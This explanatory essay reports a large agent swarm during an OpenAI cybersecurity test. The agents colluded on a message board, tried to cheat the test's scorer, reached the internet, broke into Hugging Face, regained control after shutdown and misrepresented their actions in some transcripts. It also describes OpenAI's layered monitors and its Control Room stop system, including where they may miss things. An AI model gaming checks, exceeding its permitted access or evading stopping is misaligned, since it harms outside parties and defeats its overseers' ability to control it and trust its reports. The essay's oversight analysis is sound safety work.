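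The board began with one agent asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and posted over a thousand messages. About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived, took over much of the organising and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their work, so its influence reached further. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents also agreed on words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid getting in each other's way. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the result a "sprawling hierarchy".

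So OpenAI had started a very large number of independent sessions and ended up with a swarm. Part of the swarm had a lead agent that no person had appointed.

#### Why the agents joined in

Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be done. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join.

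The agents soon found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the work. They didn't submit those answers right away because their reading of a paper about the test had led them to believe the automatic scorer would check how they got them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had apparently never built. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

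The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking online for solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Either way, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but still joined it.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could teach the others something. In a single transcript, such an experiment might look like a pointless mistake, because a reviewer can understand it only by also reading the message that requested it.

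#### When the people responsible found out

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem weeks before the attack.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents using a message board during ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
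| 5 July | After heavy use by agents brought down a shared service, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents built a new board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. No one at OpenAI connected the signs |
| 17 July | A day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
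| 19 July | An alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | Investigators linked the agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and stopped the test |

OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' role nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. The discovery followed an alert about separate actions against OpenAI's own systems. Without those actions, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, although Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI in its own investigation.

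Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the failure to signs that the company missed or didn't act on. The technical report says more specifically that, in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't know that the message board existed or what the communication between agents meant. But responders had known about a board since 27 June. That information didn't get from the responders to the leaders, much as information gets lost when one agent hands work to another.

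Taking the service offline on 5 July didn't solve the problem. The agents that built the new board ran on a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier one, and they found another way to leave messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left over from the incident and used it to regain control. An operator who stops every agent in such a group also has to clean up the shared state, and may have to find out what the model has learned. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down 311 storage areas used for messages.

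#### How reliable the accounts are

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and read, or had AI agents read, about 1,300 very long transcripts. The team used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free, and warns that it had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". It looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July and didn't check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes this.

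The reports also seem to disagree about whether the agents' records can be trusted, but both may be right, since an unaltered log can still contain a misleading record. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it assessed contained small misrepresentations of what the agent had done. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. METR's finding is more worrying for anyone building a monitor.

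### How OpenAI changed its monitoring

OpenAI already had monitors in July but used them mainly on internal coding work. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that none was active in the tests where the incident began, which leaves open whether monitors would have caught it.

In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new system running. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran this test itself and no one has published an independent check. OpenAI also knew what to look for, and a system improved in response to an incident should be expected to catch that incident.

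A real case in September is somewhat better evidence. A model in training used a configuration mistake to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the monitors caught this incident, so it can't show how many they miss.

The system OpenAI described on 29 October works in layers, and the checks that take little compute run first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI describe the layers as follows.

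| Layer | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Patterns inside the model as it works | Suspicious activity moves on, with a random 5% of the rest |
| Reviewer model | The agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases move on |
| Investigating agent | The agent's whole history, including what it held before each compaction | It reconstructs events and can run code to check them |
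| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript beside network logs and other records | It decides whether to alert a person |

OpenAI skips the probes for advanced training runs and internal coding work, and has the reviewer check them at the end of every turn and at every compaction. It plans to check them at least every 30 minutes.

This resembles the third row of the earlier table, where filtering spares people false alarms but may discard real ones. The random 5 per cent helps reveal what the probes miss. The last layer matters most for groups, because network logs can reveal contact that an agent's own transcript leaves out. The published descriptions give much less detail on how the system would recognise that agents form a group, and most of the layers start from one agent's activity.

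#### From an alert to a stop

In its August report, OpenAI set a goal of notifying someone within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. Pausing the work within an hour would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where the attack took days to develop, but far too late for Summer Yue, whose agent emptied her inbox while she ran to her computer.

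In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that every research job must consult before a model produces any output. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that it can stop a job within 35 seconds of the decision to do so. If Control Room fails, no job may continue. It operates where the models run, so researchers don't have to build a stop control into each experiment. A monitor can also order a stop without waiting for a person, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

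Control Room comes close to letting an operator stop a whole group, but it stops jobs, and a group can span several. The agents on the message board came from many runs and more than one model. Someone has to work out which jobs belong to the group before stopping them, or stop everything. OpenAI took roughly the second option after the September case, pausing the training of its most capable models until 1 October. Stopping a model's output also doesn't stop programs an agent has already started or remove files it has left behind.

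By 18 November, OpenAI said it was monitoring most uses of its models and all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that the company no longer gives its most advanced models live internet access during training.

Prevention may do more than any of this. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and instructions from its coding product, which tell agents to stay within bounds. Attacks on outside systems fell to less than one per cent of their earlier rate. If this result holds up, a monitor would have far fewer serious events to find, although a larger share of its alerts would be false.

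#### Who checks the monitors

A company can test its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of ordinary traffic, and OpenAI says it does all three. Such testing is equivalent to planting errors for a human reviewer to find, and it measures how well the monitors detect the kinds of trouble that someone has thought of.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Goodfire and Transluce will study training runs and OpenAI's own tests.

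In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter author thezvi praises the choice of assessors but points out that they won't have the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Under the terms for Apollo, one of the assessors, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

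METR has asked for more than this after incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to determine whether agents deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. Such an investigation could take months. The investigators would probably have to rely on AI to read most of the evidence, as METR's own work showed, so they would need to check that AI's work too.

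### Should large swarms be illegal?

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, thinks that monitors can't solve the problem. Davenport (2026), in *It’s the Agents, Stupid!*, published in September, argues for outlawing large swarms:

1. Agents behave well and accurately only if a person follows their work.
2. No person or team can follow more than a small group, perhaps fewer than ten agents.
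3. Nobody can therefore ensure that a large swarm behaves well, so large swarms should not run.

The conclusion also depends on Davenport's assumptions that agents can't keep track of a swarm on a person's behalf and that the danger from a badly behaved swarm outweighs what a swarm can achieve.

#### Does good conduct require a person who follows the work?

Mechanical checks can sometimes establish that agents' results are accurate even when no person has followed their work. Nobody followed the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes, but a computer could still check the logic of their proof in Lean.

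Automatically checking agents' results does not cover their conduct. ExploitGym also had an automatic scorer, and METR concluded that it would have accepted the answers the agents had obtained by cheating. A proof checker is much harder to fool than that scorer was, but neither can detect that an agent broke into a website while working. Davenport raises a similar worry about the mathematical run, in which he says agents may have accessed a researcher's data. OpenAI left open a different possibility, that such data had helped to train its models. Watching the agents could not have prevented that.

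A person who follows the work can also fail to prevent harm. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command they could see. This doesn't refute Davenport, who claims that a human is necessary, not sufficient, but it means that running ten agents is less safe than his limit suggests.

#### Can anyone follow more than ten?

How many agents one person can supervise depends on what that person has to follow. In the DARPA exercise, one commander directed up to 103 vehicles by giving orders to groups and watching the mission as a whole. Sumner ran 64 agents on one job by improving their shared rules. Davenport gives no source for the limit of ten, but it is plausible for agents on unrelated tasks that each need a careful review, and many programmers stop well before it.

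Group-level command works when the operator knows how the group is organised. The vehicles kept to a structure that people had built, but the agents on the message board built their own, and OpenAI had no display that showed it. The incident therefore supports Davenport's argument more for self-organising groups than for large groups in general.

*When “Agentic” Goes Rogue* (2026), a response to a *Science* article about swarms used for influence operations, draws that distinction. It blames the fashion of launching many loosely constrained agents and expecting coordination to emerge, and recommends the explicit coordination methods that researchers on multi-agent systems developed long before language models. This remedy would fit the Hugging Face agents poorly, because OpenAI hadn't asked them to coordinate.

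#### Can agents do the monitoring?

Davenport cites a paper in which Google DeepMind researchers draw on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom. They call ease of monitoring the most critical factor in whether shared governance can work. They expect agents to monitor each other but admit that how to do this is unsolved. Davenport concludes that people have to do the monitoring.

The September case shows that AI monitors can bring one agent among thousands to a person's attention within minutes, which no team of human readers could do. Large groups can therefore be monitored, but it is still unknown whether the monitoring is good enough, because nobody outside OpenAI has measured how often its monitors miss something.

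#### What a ban would cover

Davenport writes that "a mere 1200 agents" were being tested in July. Tens of thousands were being tested, and 1,200 of them found the board. The difference matters for his proposal because OpenAI hadn't launched a swarm, so a ban on swarms would have allowed the test, at least as OpenAI had planned it.

To prevent a repeat, a law would have to limit how many agents can run wherever they might find a way to communicate. Such a limit would also apply to the roughly 30,000 agents that do ordinary research and engineering at Anthropic, and perhaps to any large company whose employees each run a few sessions on the same network.

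#### Davenport's best reply

Those who favor limiting the number of agents can answer that scale made the harm possible. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Ten badly supervised agents can do damage, but they can't pursue dozens of lines of attack at once. A limit contains the damage when supervision fails, even if nobody understands why it failed.

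OpenAI thought the July test was sealed, and it also had warnings, trained staff and a working alert system. This counts against one possible defense of swarms, that large groups are acceptable if they work in a sealed environment, as a group searching for a proof could. Davenport could reasonably say that a company running thousands of agents should have to show in advance that it can contain, monitor and stop them, and that the law should treat the agents as unsupervised until it does.

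That is a strong argument for putting the burden of proof on the operator, but not for a ban, since anyone who met the burden could still run a swarm. OpenAI has moved towards accepting that burden. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days after Davenport's essay, proposes that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing an advanced training run. OpenAI calls a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, something to aim for, whereas Davenport would presumably want it finished before the agents start.
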